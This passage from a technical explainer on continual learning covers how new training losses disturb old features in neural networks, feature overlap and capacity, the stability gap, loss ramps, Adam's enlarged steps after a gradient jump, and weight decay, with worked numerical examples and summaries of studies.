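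Prieto and colleagues also provide a direct test of growth from the old losses. Their optimizer, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient that only scales up the logits. If the staircase still appeared under ⊥Grad, this scaling could not be its main cause.

Recording logits alongside variance also helps show whether a feature's growth affects the network's output. In their 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues point out that the small perceptron has only two outputs, so all but two dimensions of its last hidden layer are irrelevant to its answers. The easy feature's variance could grow in the irrelevant dimensions while its logit stayed the same, in which case its own loss would not be driving the growth.

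## How learning a new feature disturbs earlier ones

Training on a new question can damage old features through the same shared weights that may make them grow. The letter-task transformer is too complicated for an exact account of this damage, but Masip and colleagues derived one for a network small enough to analyze by hand, which they call the feature-reader model.

### One update in the feature-reader model

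The input is a list of feature activations, f = (f₁, …, fₙ), where fᵢ is zero if feature i is absent and positive if it is present. Features here are patterns in the input, and an answer can depend on several of them. Each feature has a *feature vector* φᵢ with m entries. The layer adds up the vectors of the active features, weighted by their activations, which gives Φf, where Φ is the matrix with the feature vectors as columns. A readout w then turns this sum into a prediction:

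ŷ = wᵀΦf

Masip and colleagues call w a probe, but unlike a linear probe on a frozen representation, it trains together with the feature vectors.

Suppose the network has learned task A and now trains on task B, with a new readout w and the loss ½(ŷ − y)². For a single example, the gradient with respect to φᵢ is (ŷ − y)·fᵢ·w. Averaging over the examples of task B and taking a step of size η gives the update:

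Δφᵢ = −η (Σⱼ γⱼaᵢⱼ − βᵢ) w

- γⱼ = wᵀφⱼ is how strongly the new readout responds to feature j.
- aᵢⱼ is the average of fᵢfⱼ, which is large if features i and j are often active together.
- βᵢ is the average of y·fᵢ, which measures how well feature i predicts the new answer.

The bracketed term is the average prediction error weighted by the activation of feature i. Every feature vector therefore moves parallel to the new readout, and the features differ only in how far they move and whether they move in the same or the opposite direction.

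If task B never activates feature i, then aᵢⱼ and βᵢ are both zero and the vector stays where it is, unless weight decay shrinks it. This is the best case. Masip and colleagues describe the worst case as one where the tasks share features but give them conflicting roles. Feature i is then often active together with features that the new readout relies on, and βᵢ has the opposite sign from before, so the bracket is large.

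A feature can also be active but uninformative, with βᵢ close to zero. The update then reduces the new readout's response to it, and the new loss does not penalize losing the feature. The letter task seems closest to this case, because the letters for the old questions are still in every string but the old answers are independent of the new one.

For example, take an old feature with the vector (1, 0) and an old readout that is also (1, 0), so the old readout returns 1 when the feature is on. The new readout is (0.6, 0.8) and the step size is 0.1. The feature is uninformative for the new task, has a mean squared activation of 1 and is never active together with another feature. Then γ = 0.6, and

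Δφ = −0.1 × 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.036, −0.048)

The vector becomes (0.964, −0.048), so the old readout returns 0.964 instead of 1. If the new readout were (0, 1), γ would be zero and nothing would change.

If the new readout stayed fixed, further steps would take the vector to (0.64, −0.48), where the new readout no longer responds to the old feature and the old readout returns 0.64. The actual damage would be smaller because the new readout moves too. The same gradient step changes it from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.54, 0.8), which already makes it less sensitive to the old feature.

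This calculation leaves out the old loss, which incremental joint training still includes. But if the old answers are already accurate, the gradient of the old loss is close to zero, so the first step is nearly the same with or without the old loss.

### Rotation, fading and overlap

Masip and colleagues split every change in a feature vector into a *rotation*, which changes its direction, and a *scaling*, which changes its length. They call a decrease in length *fading*. In the example, the vector rotates by about 37 degrees and its length falls from 1 to 0.8. The old readout no longer matches the vector's direction or length, and this mismatch is called *readout misalignment*.

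*Overlap* means that two feature vectors are not at right angles, so a readout for one also picks up some of the other. Allocated capacity measures how much of a direction a feature has to itself:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, describe this score as the fraction of a dimension that a feature uses. They also prove that the scores of all features in a layer add up to no more than the number of dimensions. With two features in two dimensions, the scores come out like this:

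| φ₁ | φ₂ | C₁ | C₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| (0.5, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.41 | 0.92 |

Halving the first vector costs it capacity only because it overlaps with the second one, which gains capacity as a result.

Overlap is unavoidable when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, which is the typical case of superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) shows that small networks store more features as the features become rarer in the data. When features are common, the networks store only the two most important ones, at right angles. As features become rarer, the networks store four, in two opposite pairs, and then five, in a pentagon. Each feature in a regular pentagon has a capacity of 0.4, so the five capacities add up to the two available dimensions. Overlap depends on the angles between feature vectors,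 so a unit that responds to two features doesn't prove that they overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of two perpendicular vectors that both turn by 45 degrees. Every unit then responds to both features, but the vectors are still perpendicular and don't overlap.

An old feature's capacity can increase even while the answer for that feature gets worse. If the new task's feature has the vector (0.6, 0.8), the old feature starts with a capacity of 0.74. When the old feature's vector has moved to (0.64, −0.48), it is at right angles to the new one and the old feature's capacity is 1, but the old readout returns only 0.64.

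### Five tasks in a toy network

To test the formula, Masip and colleagues built the model with 80 features and 20 dimensions. They fine-tuned it on five regression tasks in sequence, with five new readouts per task. Each feature was absent from 90% of the examples, so about eight were active at a time. They trained with Adam and averaged the results over five runs.

At one extreme, the Full condition, any of the 80 features could be active in any task, but each task's answers depended only on its own subset. At the other extreme, the None condition, each task activated only its own features. The Full condition produced the most forgetting, with more overlap and more fading. The old readouts also picked up more signal from features irrelevant to their task. The None condition largely protected the old features, as the formula predicts.

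In Full, adding more readouts per task made the forgetting, overlap and fading worse. A single readout moves feature vectors along one line and leaves unchanged any vector that lies entirely in the other m − 1 dimensions. With p readouts pointing in different directions, a vector stays unchanged only if it lies entirely in the remaining m − p dimensions, which is 15 out of 20 in the standard toy model.

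Masip and colleagues also found that adding linear layers to the encoder destroyed most of the feature capacity in Full. Even None showed some forgetting. Its old features lost little capacity, but their vectors grew, so the old readouts produced outputs that were too large. The guarantee for inactive features doesn't hold in a deep encoder, where each feature vector is a product of several weight matrices. All features share the later matrices, so an update for an active feature can change the vector of an inactive one.

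Masip and colleagues conjecture that depth favours fading in particular, because keeping a vector's direction takes coordination between layers, while a change in any single layer can shorten the vector.

They also varied the role of the shared features. With all features active in every task, they obtained these forgetting scores, where 0 means no loss and 1 means a complete loss:

| Role of the old features in later tasks | Forgetting |
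| --- | --- |
| Same as before | 0.21 |
| Uninformative | 0.36 |
| Opposite | 0.33 |

Uninformative features did slightly worse than features with conflicting roles, even though the latter were labelled the "worst case". The difference is small for an average over five runs, but it suggests that a new question can disturb old ones without contradicting them.

The three kinds of damage also look different inside the network. When the roles stayed the same, newly trained linear probes recovered nearly all the old answers, because the vectors had only grown longer and made the old readouts overshoot. When the roles were opposite, even new probes lost 0.16 on the same scale, although the vectors had grown longer and their capacity had increased. Masip and colleagues suspect that the errors from overlapping features had cancelled out in the old arrangement but no longer did in the new one.

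### Fading in a Vision Transformer

The features of a real network aren't known in advance, so Masip and colleagues had to estimate them. They trained a Vision Transformer with six layers of width 128. This type of network cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. The dataset, Split CIFAR-10, divides ten classes of photographs into five tasks of two classes each, and every task had its own output head. They repeated the experiment with four random seeds.

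After the last task, Masip and colleagues trained a *crosscoder* on the activations of the five networks saved during training. A crosscoder describes each activation as a mixture of a few features from a shared dictionary, here six out of 192. Each feature has a separate vector in each saved network, so they could follow it from task to task. For each task, they tracked the five features that mattered most to the answer.

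As accuracy on old tasks fell, overlap in the last layer stayed fairly stable, and the main change was that the old feature vectors became shorter. The experiment used no weight decay, so decay can't explain the shortening. The vectors grew only during the second task, probably because telling cats from automobiles uses many of the same features as the first task, telling dogs from trucks.

To separate fading from misalignment, they built a new output head for each old task from the current feature vectors, weighted by their original importance. This restored accuracy on the first task but barely helped the others, which they take as evidence that fading was the dominant cause. The test is not quite conclusive, because the new head corrects for direction but not for length. A feature that has shrunk to half its length contributes only a quarter as much to the head's output as it did before.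 A newly trained linear probe would better show whether the information was still there.

In the two earlier layers that Masip and colleagues examined, the old features gained capacity and their vectors grew, which is surprising given earlier reports that early layers stay mostly unchanged. In the last layer, the vectors shrank less and overlap increased more when all ten classes shared one output head. They call these results preliminary. A crosscoder only approximates the network's features, and a different seed can produce a different dictionary.

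### Why interference might grow with each addition

The feature-reader model explains why a new loss disturbs old features. Lampinen and colleagues also observed that the disturbance in the letter-task decoder grew with each new loss, and the reason for this growth is less clear.

One possible reason is that the number of safe dimensions, m − p, shrinks. In sequential fine-tuning, p stays the same if every task has the same number of readouts, because old readouts no longer produce gradients. In incremental joint training, the old readouts remain in use, so p can rise with each question. But if each of the eight yes/no questions takes up one direction in 128 dimensions, the number of safe dimensions only drops from 127 to 120, which is too small a change to explain much on its own.

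The total damage could also grow simply because there are more old features to disturb. The second loss can disturb one old feature, and the eighth can disturb seven. If every addition did the same damage to each old feature, the eighth would do seven times as much total damage as the second. Lampinen and colleagues don't say whether individual features dropped further each time or only more of them dropped.

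The same ambiguity affects results on longer task sequences. *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation* (2026) reports that forgetting increases with the number of tasks, with accuracy losses of up to 20% for ten tasks. But total forgetting can increase even if each task does less damage than the one before. *STABLE* (2026) tests an optimizer that limits how far each task moves the network. Average forgetting was 4.15% after 10 tasks, 8.63% after 50 and 9.88% after 100. It rose by about 0.11 percentage points per task between the 10th and the 50th, but by only 0.025 per task after that.

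Crowding is a third possibility. As more features fill the layer, each new one has less free space and has to overlap with the old ones. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, provides a useful yardstick by studying frozen features with one trainable linear readout. If a new task changes the readout by Δ, the old loss rises by exactly

½ΔᵀΣ_AΔ

where Σ_A contains the average products of the layer's activations on task A. This is half the mean squared change in the old answers, so a change along directions that the old inputs never activate does no damage. Störk restricted each new task to such unused directions. With 24 dimensions and two per task, there was room for 12 tasks, and errors appeared abruptly once the tasks had used up the space.

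By this measure, the 2024 transformer had plenty of room, since eight features in 128 dimensions could each have an allocated capacity of 1. They would fill the layer only if they took up 16 dimensions each on average. Some of the harder questions probably need more than one dimension, because the network has to combine several letter matches. With four letters, there are 16 combinations of match and mismatch, which span at most 15 dimensions. The same count for all eight questions adds up to 66 dimensions, about half of the 128 available.

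A layer that recorded the exact identity of all 23 relevant letters would need up to 184 dimensions. But each answer has its own activation vector in the decoder and depends on at most four letters, which take up 32 dimensions, so the decoder's activations are unlikely to have run out of dimensions. The shared weights might still be crowded. Training the same transformer at several widths would help to settle this, because interference should grow more slowly in wider networks if crowding is the cause.

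Gradient descent doesn't necessarily use the free space, though. A randomly chosen direction in 128 dimensions has an average squared overlap of 1/128 with any given feature vector. In the worked example, a new readout with that much overlap would eventually reduce the old readout's signal by less than 1%. Substantial interference therefore suggests that new questions reuse directions or weights that the old ones already use. The single-unit measurements in the perceptron also suggest reuse, since the hard feature mostly ended up in units that already carried the easy one. If each trained question makes the existing weights more useful for the next, reuse, and therefore interference, could increase with every addition. No one has tested this in the transformer.

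The optimizer may add to the disturbance. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) describes an experiment in which the labels change at random and the gradients suddenly become much larger. Adam's running average of gradients then adapts faster than its running average of squared gradients, so the first updates are too large. Training with Adam's default settings collapsed, but a larger ε and a faster-adapting average of squared gradients prevented this.

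According to *Adam on Local Time* (2024), the first update after a very large jump in the gradient is about √10 (3.2) times the intended size at the usual settings. If the gradient then stays constant, Adam's formula implies that updates peak at about 6.6 times the intended size after a dozen steps. *Adapt or Forget* (2026) derives error bounds for Adam on changing objectives that also get worse when the running averages are out of date.

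This could help explain why new losses disturbed the decoder despite the gradual ramp, but it doesn't obviously explain why later losses did more damage. If anything, the gradient noise from a growing number of old losses should make later jumps milder.

### Weak, overlapping features are the most vulnerable

Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, studied a crowded network. A fixed random network turned 50 features into a signal of 2,000 numbers, and a fixed rule assigned each example to one of 25 classes. A trainable encoder compressed the signal into nine numbers in one setting and five in another. The network learned the tasks one at a time, and each task used a separate set of features. Training on each new task also included stored examples from earlier ones, a method known as replay.

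Because the researchers had built the features themselves, they could activate one at a time and record its vector. They tracked each vector's length R and its overlap S, the sum of the squared projections of all other feature vectors onto its direction. Overlap generally rose over time, but it dipped whenever a new task began, then recovered and continued to rise.

Some of this rise may come from vectors growing longer rather than from crowding. S depends on the lengths of the other vectors as well as their angles, so doubling every vector's length quadruples S even if the angles stay the same. The dips could likewise come from vectors briefly shrinking when a task begins.

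Features lost length fastest when they were weak and overlapped heavily with others. Strong features held up much better, even with high overlap. Allocated capacity combines these two conditions in one number, because its formula can be rewritten as

C = R² / (R² + S)

A weak feature with high overlap has low capacity by definition. For the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), R is 1 and S is 0.36, so the capacity is 0.74, as before.

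This finding comes from an equation that Wasilewski and colleagues fitted to the changes in R. Its terms varied between runs, although the signs of the most important ones were stable. The researchers measured forgetting by the length of the vectors and did not link it to accuracy. If the result carries over to the letter task, the harder questions, which explain less variance in the decoder, should lose a larger fraction of their strength with each addition.

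### Old tasks that become more robust

Interference can also shrink as tasks are added. Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, found this when training continued on the old tasks alongside each new one. They trained an image network on ten yes/no questions, such as whether a picture contains a red object. Each episode added one question and continued until the network reached 95% accuracy on all questions so far. Half of the training examples were for the new question, and the old questions shared the other half equally. They ran this 180 times with different question types and orders.

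Learning the second question strongly interfered with the first, but the old questions needed less and less retraining as the episodes went on. By the last few episodes, adding a new question hardly affected the first.

The retraining counts are a little hard to interpret because the old questions also benefit from training on one another, so Davidson and Mozer ran a more direct test. At the start of each episode, they copied the network and trained the copy on the new question alone. The first question was forgotten quickly after one episode of practice and much more slowly after nine. Apart from the first two questions, those introduced later were also forgotten more slowly from the outset, so practice on the question itself was not the only factor.

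Two changes reduced the early interference. Mixing questions about colour, shape and texture in a sequence nearly eliminated the damage from the second question to the first. The damage also largely disappeared when the first image-processing layer received information about which question to answer, which only the later layers had received in the original design. Both results fit the idea that interference comes from reusing the same internal features for different answers.

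The experiments differ in several ways that could affect the trend:

| | Training on old features or tasks | Available space | Measure | Trend with additions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Every old loss, on every string | 8 features, width 128 | Variance explained | Interference grows |
| Wasilewski and colleagues | Stored examples | 50 features, 9 or 5 dimensions | Vector length and overlap | Overlap rises |
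| Davidson and Mozer | Half of the examples | 10 questions, 512 units per late layer | Accuracy and retraining | Interference shrinks |

Continued practice can't explain the difference between the first and last rows, since both experiments kept training the old answers. A lack of capacity is also an unlikely explanation. Davidson and Mozer checked that their network could learn 30 questions at once, so ten were well within its capacity, and the 2024 transformer also seems to have had more than enough.

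How the questions relate to each other may matter more. Questions about objects in a picture can draw on the same general visual processing, so the network may need to change little once it has learned to find and describe objects. In the letter task, every question concerns a different chunk and has its own target, so the network may be able to reuse less of what it has learned without changing it. Davidson and Mozer's results support this only in part, because mixed question types gave about the same benefit as uniform ones after the first two episodes.

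Much of the disagreement might also come from the difference in measures. A feature can lose much of its variance before its accuracy drops, so the old answers in the transformer could have become more robust even as the dips in variance grew. One could test this by copying the letter-task transformer before each addition and training the copy on the new loss alone, as Davidson and Mozer did.

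## Drop and recovery when the old losses stay on

In the letter-task decoder, old features lost variance when a new loss came on and then recovered, although their own losses had probably stayed on throughout. Researchers in continual learning, the study of networks that learn tasks one after another, call a very similar pattern in accuracy the *stability gap*.

### How researchers found the stability gap

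Researchers usually tested a network only after it had finished each task, when accuracy on the old tasks had already recovered. *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) tested it after every training step. Most of its experiments used replay, which keeps the old losses on but computes them from a small stored sample of old examples. One benchmark split 100 classes of photographs into 20 tasks. At the end of training, the average accuracy over all tasks was 32.9%, but the lowest accuracy each old task had reached since the network learned it averaged 0.5%. Testing every 1,000 steps would have put this average at 3.6%.

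The drop was deeper when the tasks were less alike. De Lange and colleagues used three handwritten-digit tasks and rotated the images further in each one. Raising the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees lowered the average minimum accuracy from 94.3% to 69.2%, but lowered the final average accuracy by only 6.6 percentage points.

An obvious suspect was the small sample of old examples. Hess and colleagues ruled this out in 2023 by keeping all the old data. In their Domain CIFAR benchmark, the network sorts photographs into 20 broad groups, and each of the five tasks adds one new kind of object to every group. Accuracy on the first task still fell sharply whenever a new task began. The table gives their results for four benchmarks, averaged over five runs:

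| Benchmark | Stored sample: lowest, final | All old data: lowest, final |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotated digits | 83.1%, 91.9% | 86.7%, 97.5% |
| Domain CIFAR | 33.2%, 48.6% | 42.9%, 52.4% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 12.4%, 22.8% | 22.5%, 32.2% |
| Split Mini-ImageNet | 8.6%, 16.9% | 16.5%, 28.1% |

Old tasks can also improve later in training, so the difference between the lowest and the final accuracy doesn't measure the drop alone. Hess and colleagues repeated the experiments with a single pass through the data and a lower learning rate for the photographs. The accuracy curves for the photographs then showed no clear gap, but the accuracy on Domain CIFAR with all old data still had a low of 35.5% and a final value of 49.8%. These runs also show that the stability gap doesn't appear under all training conditions.

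The stability gap can occur even when the new task doesn't differ from the old one. Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, cite earlier work that found the gap when all tasks came from the same distribution and the old data stayed in training. Lee and Storkey (2023), in *Chunking*, also observed it with identically distributed chunks, though they discarded each chunk after use. A network that has fitted its old examples closely still makes errors on new ones, so new examples of the same kind can produce much larger gradients than the old ones.

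*The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven, 2026) found the same pattern in networks that learn from rewards. The networks had to balance a pole in three tasks, which differed only in a random rotation or reflection of the four numbers describing the system. Training continued on every task introduced so far, in equal shares. The researchers tested four learning algorithms with 50 random seeds each. All four lost much of their earlier performance after at least one task switch, then recovered partly or completely.

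### Why the old losses react late

Because a well-learned task has almost no gradient left, the first updates after a switch follow the new loss almost alone. These updates damage the old answers, which raises the old loss and gives it a gradient again, and this gradient then pulls the weights back. Keeping the old losses on therefore seems to repair damage more than prevent it. De Lange and colleagues proposed this explanation for the drop and recovery, and found that the gradient from the replayed examples was close to zero just after a switch.

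A network with just two weights, x and y, is enough to reproduce the pattern. Let the old loss be ½(x + y − 1)² and the new loss ½ · 9(y − 1)². Training on the old loss has ended at (1, 0), where that loss is zero. The point (0, 1) satisfies both losses. When both are on, the gradient is:

∂L/∂x = x + y − 1

∂L/∂y = (x + y − 1) + 9(y − 1)

Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 then gives:

| Step | x | y | Old loss | New loss |
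| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.9 | 0.328 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 0.829 | 0.909 | 0.272 | 0.037 |
| 10 | 0.432 | 0.953 | 0.074 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 0.170 | 0.981 | 0.011 | 0.002 |

At the first step, the old loss contributes nothing to the gradient, so only y moves. This brings x + y to 1.9 when it should be 1. At the next step, the two losses' gradients on y cancel (0.9 in each direction), and x begins to fall. The old loss then shrinks by about 17% per step. The first step causes the entire rise in the old loss, and a little of that rise remains after 19 steps of recovery.

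*Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (2024) gives the same explanation for language models that continue training on text from a new domain. It adds that the new gradient shrinks as the model learns the new material, which also helps the two gradients balance.

In the example, training could satisfy both losses without ever raising the old one. On the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), x + y is always 1, so the old loss stays at zero. Gradient descent leaves this line because the gradient for x is zero until x + y differs from 1. Smaller steps reduce the overshoot, but even with infinitely small steps, the old loss would peak at 0.248.

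It is less clear how often such paths exist in real networks. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy, 2025) cites an experiment on photographs that found a straight low-loss path, which training left at every switch. Pusch and colleagues tested networks on the straight lines between the weights saved after successive tasks. For two of their algorithms, these networks did almost as well on the first task as the saved ones, although performance had dropped markedly during training. For the other two, performance also fell along the line. A curved path might have avoided the drop, but they did not search for one.

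The recovery can also be incomplete. In *Overcoming the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2023), each training session mixed old and new examples for 600 steps. Accuracy on the old task dropped sharply, recovered slowly and did not return to its original level. Full recovery is guaranteed in the two-weight example because one point minimizes both losses and gradient descent can converge only to that point.

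### What a ramp changes

Suppose the new loss in the example has weight c. The first step then raises the old loss to 0.405c², which is 0.004 for c = 0.1. If c stays at 0.1, the old loss keeps rising for a few more steps and peaks at 0.036. The peak is low because the old gradient has to balance only a tenth of the new one.

A ramp starts with a small weight and raises it gradually:

| Weight of the new loss | Highest old loss |
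| --- | --- |
| 1 from the first step | 0.405 |
| Rises to 1 over 10 steps | 0.198 |
| Rises to 1 over 100 steps | 0.050 |

In the 100-step ramp, the old loss peaks at step 18, when the new loss's weight c is only 0.18. By then y has covered almost two thirds of the distance to its target, and it is close to the target when the new loss reaches full weight. For much longer ramps, doubling the length roughly halves the peak. All these schedules end at (0, 1), so the ramp only reduces the temporary rise in the old loss. A real network has many possible end points, and a ramp could lead to a different one.

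Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, tested a similar idea in full-sized experiments. At the start of each new phase, they trained on

(1 − α) · old loss + α · new loss

and raised α linearly from 0 to 1. They report a smaller temporary collapse after task switches. The networks also tended to end up better at the new task, in settings that ranged from image recognition to language-model fine-tuning. Patil and colleagues suggest that a sudden switch destroys features that would have been useful for the new task too.

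This supports using a ramp, but it doesn't test incremental joint training, because the old loss fades out as the new one comes in. The protection should be stronger when the old loss stays at full weight throughout, as in the letter task. The published decoder curves all come from runs with a ramp, so they don't show how much worse a sudden switch would have been.

### Adam's enlarged steps

The example uses plain gradient descent, but the letter-task transformer trained with AdamW, whose steps can be several times too long just after a jump in the gradient. The size of this excess follows from Adam's update, α · m/√v. At the default settings, its two running averages change at each step as follows:

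m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

Suppose training on the old losses has gone on for so long that m and v are both close to zero. (Adam's corrections for starting at zero have also faded by then.) If the gradient suddenly jumps to a constant value g, the averages after n steps are

m = (1 − 0.9ⁿ)g

v = (1 − 0.999ⁿ)g²

and the size of the step, as a multiple of α, is

(1 − 0.9ⁿ) / √(1 − 0.999ⁿ)

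| Steps since the jump | Step size as a multiple of α |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 5.8 |
| 12 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 |

The steps stay too large until v, which averages over about 1,000 steps, adjusts to the new gradient. Over the first 100 steps, the weight moves about 4.7 times as far as it would at the normal step size. The size of g cancels out, so even a weak new gradient has this effect if the gradient was zero before it.

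The ramp in the 2024 experiment lasted about 3,200 steps, roughly three times the averaging window of v. Even a ramp that long would not let v keep up if the gradient had been zero beforehand. When the gradient grows linearly from zero, the same update rules give a peak update of about 7.2 after 20 steps, slightly more than for a sudden jump.

The ramp helps limit enlarged steps because noise in the old gradients keeps v above zero. If the noise is a tenth as large as the full new gradient, a sudden switch produces average steps of up to 5.1 times α, while a linear ramp over 3,200 steps produces at most about 1.6 times α. These figures are calculated using Adam's default settings, not measured. A small weight on the new loss also helps regardless of step length, because the old gradient can balance the new one after less damage.

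### How much the optimizer matters

Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues compared optimizers under incremental joint training on five image benchmarks. They tuned the learning rate for each optimizer and ran every experiment five times. The table shows the average drop in accuracy after a switch, as a percentage of the accuracy before it. The last column shows their own method, gain modulation.

| Benchmark | Plain gradient descent | With momentum | Adam | Gain modulation |
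| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split MNIST | 3.4 | 26.7 | 28.3 | 1.7 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 24.1 | 42.5 | 31.0 | 13.4 |
| Split mini-ImageNet | 33.2 | 40.9 | 38.4 | 30.0 |
| Rotated MNIST | 5.3 | 11.7 | 9.2 | 5.4 |
| Domain CIFAR-100 | 24.3 | 23.2 | 25.6 | 22.4 |

Adam had a larger drop than plain gradient descent on every benchmark, although the difference on Domain CIFAR-100 was well within the spread between runs. But momentum, which keeps a running average of gradients and doesn't divide by √v, had about as large a drop. Momentum can carry the weights further in the direction of the new loss even after the old gradient has returned. Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues also set Adam's average of squared gradients to span about 100 steps instead of 1,000. By the formula above, this limits the steps to 2.1 times α, so large steps probably don't explain most of Adam's drop in these experiments.

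Resetting the optimizer's averages at each switch often made the drop smaller but didn't remove it. Pusch and colleagues reset Adam at every switch in their main experiments, which should prevent old averages from enlarging the steps, and the drop still appeared. It also appeared when they kept the averages.

In a bachelor's thesis, *Reaching for Resilience*, Obis (2025) compared five optimizers on rotated digits, again with all old data. More momentum made the drop deeper but shorter. Adam's drop was large, although Obis had predicted that Adam would do best. RMSprop, which divides by √v but uses the current gradient in place of Adam's running average m, gave the best combination of a small, short drop and high accuracy. RMSprop's result is hard to explain if enlarged steps are the main cause of the drop. With the same averaging window, its first step after a quiet period would be even larger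 than Adam's largest, because no m delays it. Enlarged steps may deepen the drop, but the gap doesn't depend on them.

The size of the drop also changes from one switch to the next. In the benchmarks that add new classes, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues found the largest drop at the first switch and smaller ones later, because each new pair or group of classes changes the training data less. In the letter-task decoder, the drops grew at later switches. A shrinking share of new material can't explain the difference, because each new question in the letter task also made up a smaller share of the losses. The content of the tasks may matter. In Split CIFAR-10, the drop in the first task, which contains vehicles, almost vanished while the network learned animals but returned when the last task added more vehicles.

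### Accuracy and variance can recover differently

These studies mostly measure accuracy (or reward), while the 2024 experiment measured variance explained, which a change in the final readout alone can't lower.

Łapacz and colleagues separated the effects of the readout and the representation in image networks. These networks normally pick a class with a trained linear layer, the classification head. The researchers kept the rest of the trained network the same and replaced the head with a nearest-mean classifier, which averages the representations of each class and assigns a new image to the class with the closest average. With averages computed from all the training data, the relative drop in accuracy was 12% to 29%, depending on the benchmark, compared with 49% to 63% with the head.

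They conclude that the head causes most of the stability gap and treat the remaining drop as an upper limit on the part due to the representation. This remaining drop is the closest counterpart to the drops in the decoder. The comparison is rough because they trained with 2,000 stored images instead of all the old data, and tested only once per pass through the data, which can miss very short drops. The head might also matter less in the letter task, because each letter question has its own yes/no answer, whereas their new classes compete with old ones for the same prediction.

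An old loss trains the network to give correct answers, whether or not it returns to its earlier representation, so a feature could regain full accuracy with less variance than before or along a different direction. The late gradient of the old loss explains why the decoder's old answers would recover if they had become less accurate, but it explains the recovery in variance only to the extent that those answers depend on the variance.

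### Remedies and final performance

Hess and colleagues thought a smaller gap might also improve the final result, because relearning old tasks after every switch looks wasteful. They tested gradient projection, which removes the part of an update that points against the gradient of the old loss. One version, A-GEM, which treats all the old tasks as a single loss, made no significant difference to the gap or the final accuracy.

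The two-weight example suggests why. At the first step the old gradient is zero, so the update can't conflict with it. After that, following the combined gradient already reduces the old loss. With a step size of 0.1, projection would therefore never change an update, and the damage would be the same as without it.

The stricter version, GEM, checks each old task separately. With all old data, it raised final accuracy on rotated digits from 97.5% to 97.8%, but accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 fell from 32.2% to 16.5%.

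Gain modulation multiplies a unit's incoming weights by a factor that rises when the network's predictions are uncertain and then decays. A new task makes the predictions uncertain, so the factor rises just after a switch. On Split MNIST, using the same signal to raise the learning rate directly produced the largest drop of any variant tested, so larger steps alone don't explain why gain modulation reduces the drop. However, plain gradient descent already avoided most of the drop on both digit benchmarks, and gain modulation was clearly better only on Split CIFAR-10. Final accuracy hardly changed. On Domain CIFAR-100, it was 68.7% with gain modulation and 69.2% with Adam. Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues say their method does not bring the improvement in final performance that Hess and colleagues had hoped for.

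*Mind the Gap* compared another method, layerwise proximal replay, with ordinary incremental joint training on rotated digits. Layerwise proximal replay consistently made the drops smaller, and the improvement was statistically significant at higher learning rates, but performance on later tasks was worse.

On CIFAR-100 with five tasks, the nearest-mean classifier reduced the relative drop from 54% to 24% and raised final accuracy from 25.5% to 35.2%, using only the stored images of old classes to compute their averages. The network had gone through the same training in both cases, so the gain can't come from preventing the damage and relearning. Part of it comes from a weaker bias towards the most recent classes.

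The largest gains come from a setting where the old losses are off. The optimizer in *STABLE* pulls the weights back towards their values at the end of the previous task. The pull strengthens when the weights move beyond a set distance and weakens when they return. On a sequence of 100 image tasks, training the same small set of weights gave a final accuracy of 73.1% with this optimizer and 0.7% with Adam. Without the old losses, training with Adam doesn't repair the damage after a switch, so limiting the initial drift matters far more in this setting than in incremental joint training.

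## How weight decay shrinks learned features

Late in a stage, some features in the letter-task decoder lost variance, and Lampinen and colleagues thought weight decay was the likely cause. We can roughly check this explanation by using AdamW's formula to calculate how much weight decay can remove in a given number of steps.

### How much of an old update survives

Each step of AdamW multiplies whatever is already in a weight by 1 − αλ and then subtracts αu, where u is the rescaled gradient m/(√v + ε). After T further steps, an update therefore keeps the fraction

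(1 − αλ)^T ≈ exp(−αλT)

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) call this fraction the cumulative weight decay. If the learning rate changes during training, αT is replaced by the sum of the learning rates over those steps. With α = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, 90% of an update is left after 1,000 steps, 37% after 10,000 and 0.7% after 50,000.

Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, point out that this makes each weight a moving average of past values of −u/λ, plus what remains of its initial value. An update from T steps ago counts in proportion to exp(−αλT), so the average reaches back about 1/(αλ) steps, or 10,000 in the example. A weight can therefore keep the same value for a million steps while retaining almost nothing from the early updates, if new gradients keep replacing what decays.

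λ alone is a poor measure of how strong the decay is, because the memory of 1/(αλ) steps also depends on the learning rate α. Wang and Aitchison trained image networks and a small language model on datasets of different sizes. The best λ fell as the dataset grew, but the best memory length, measured in passes through the data, stayed roughly the same.

### The balance when the loss stays on

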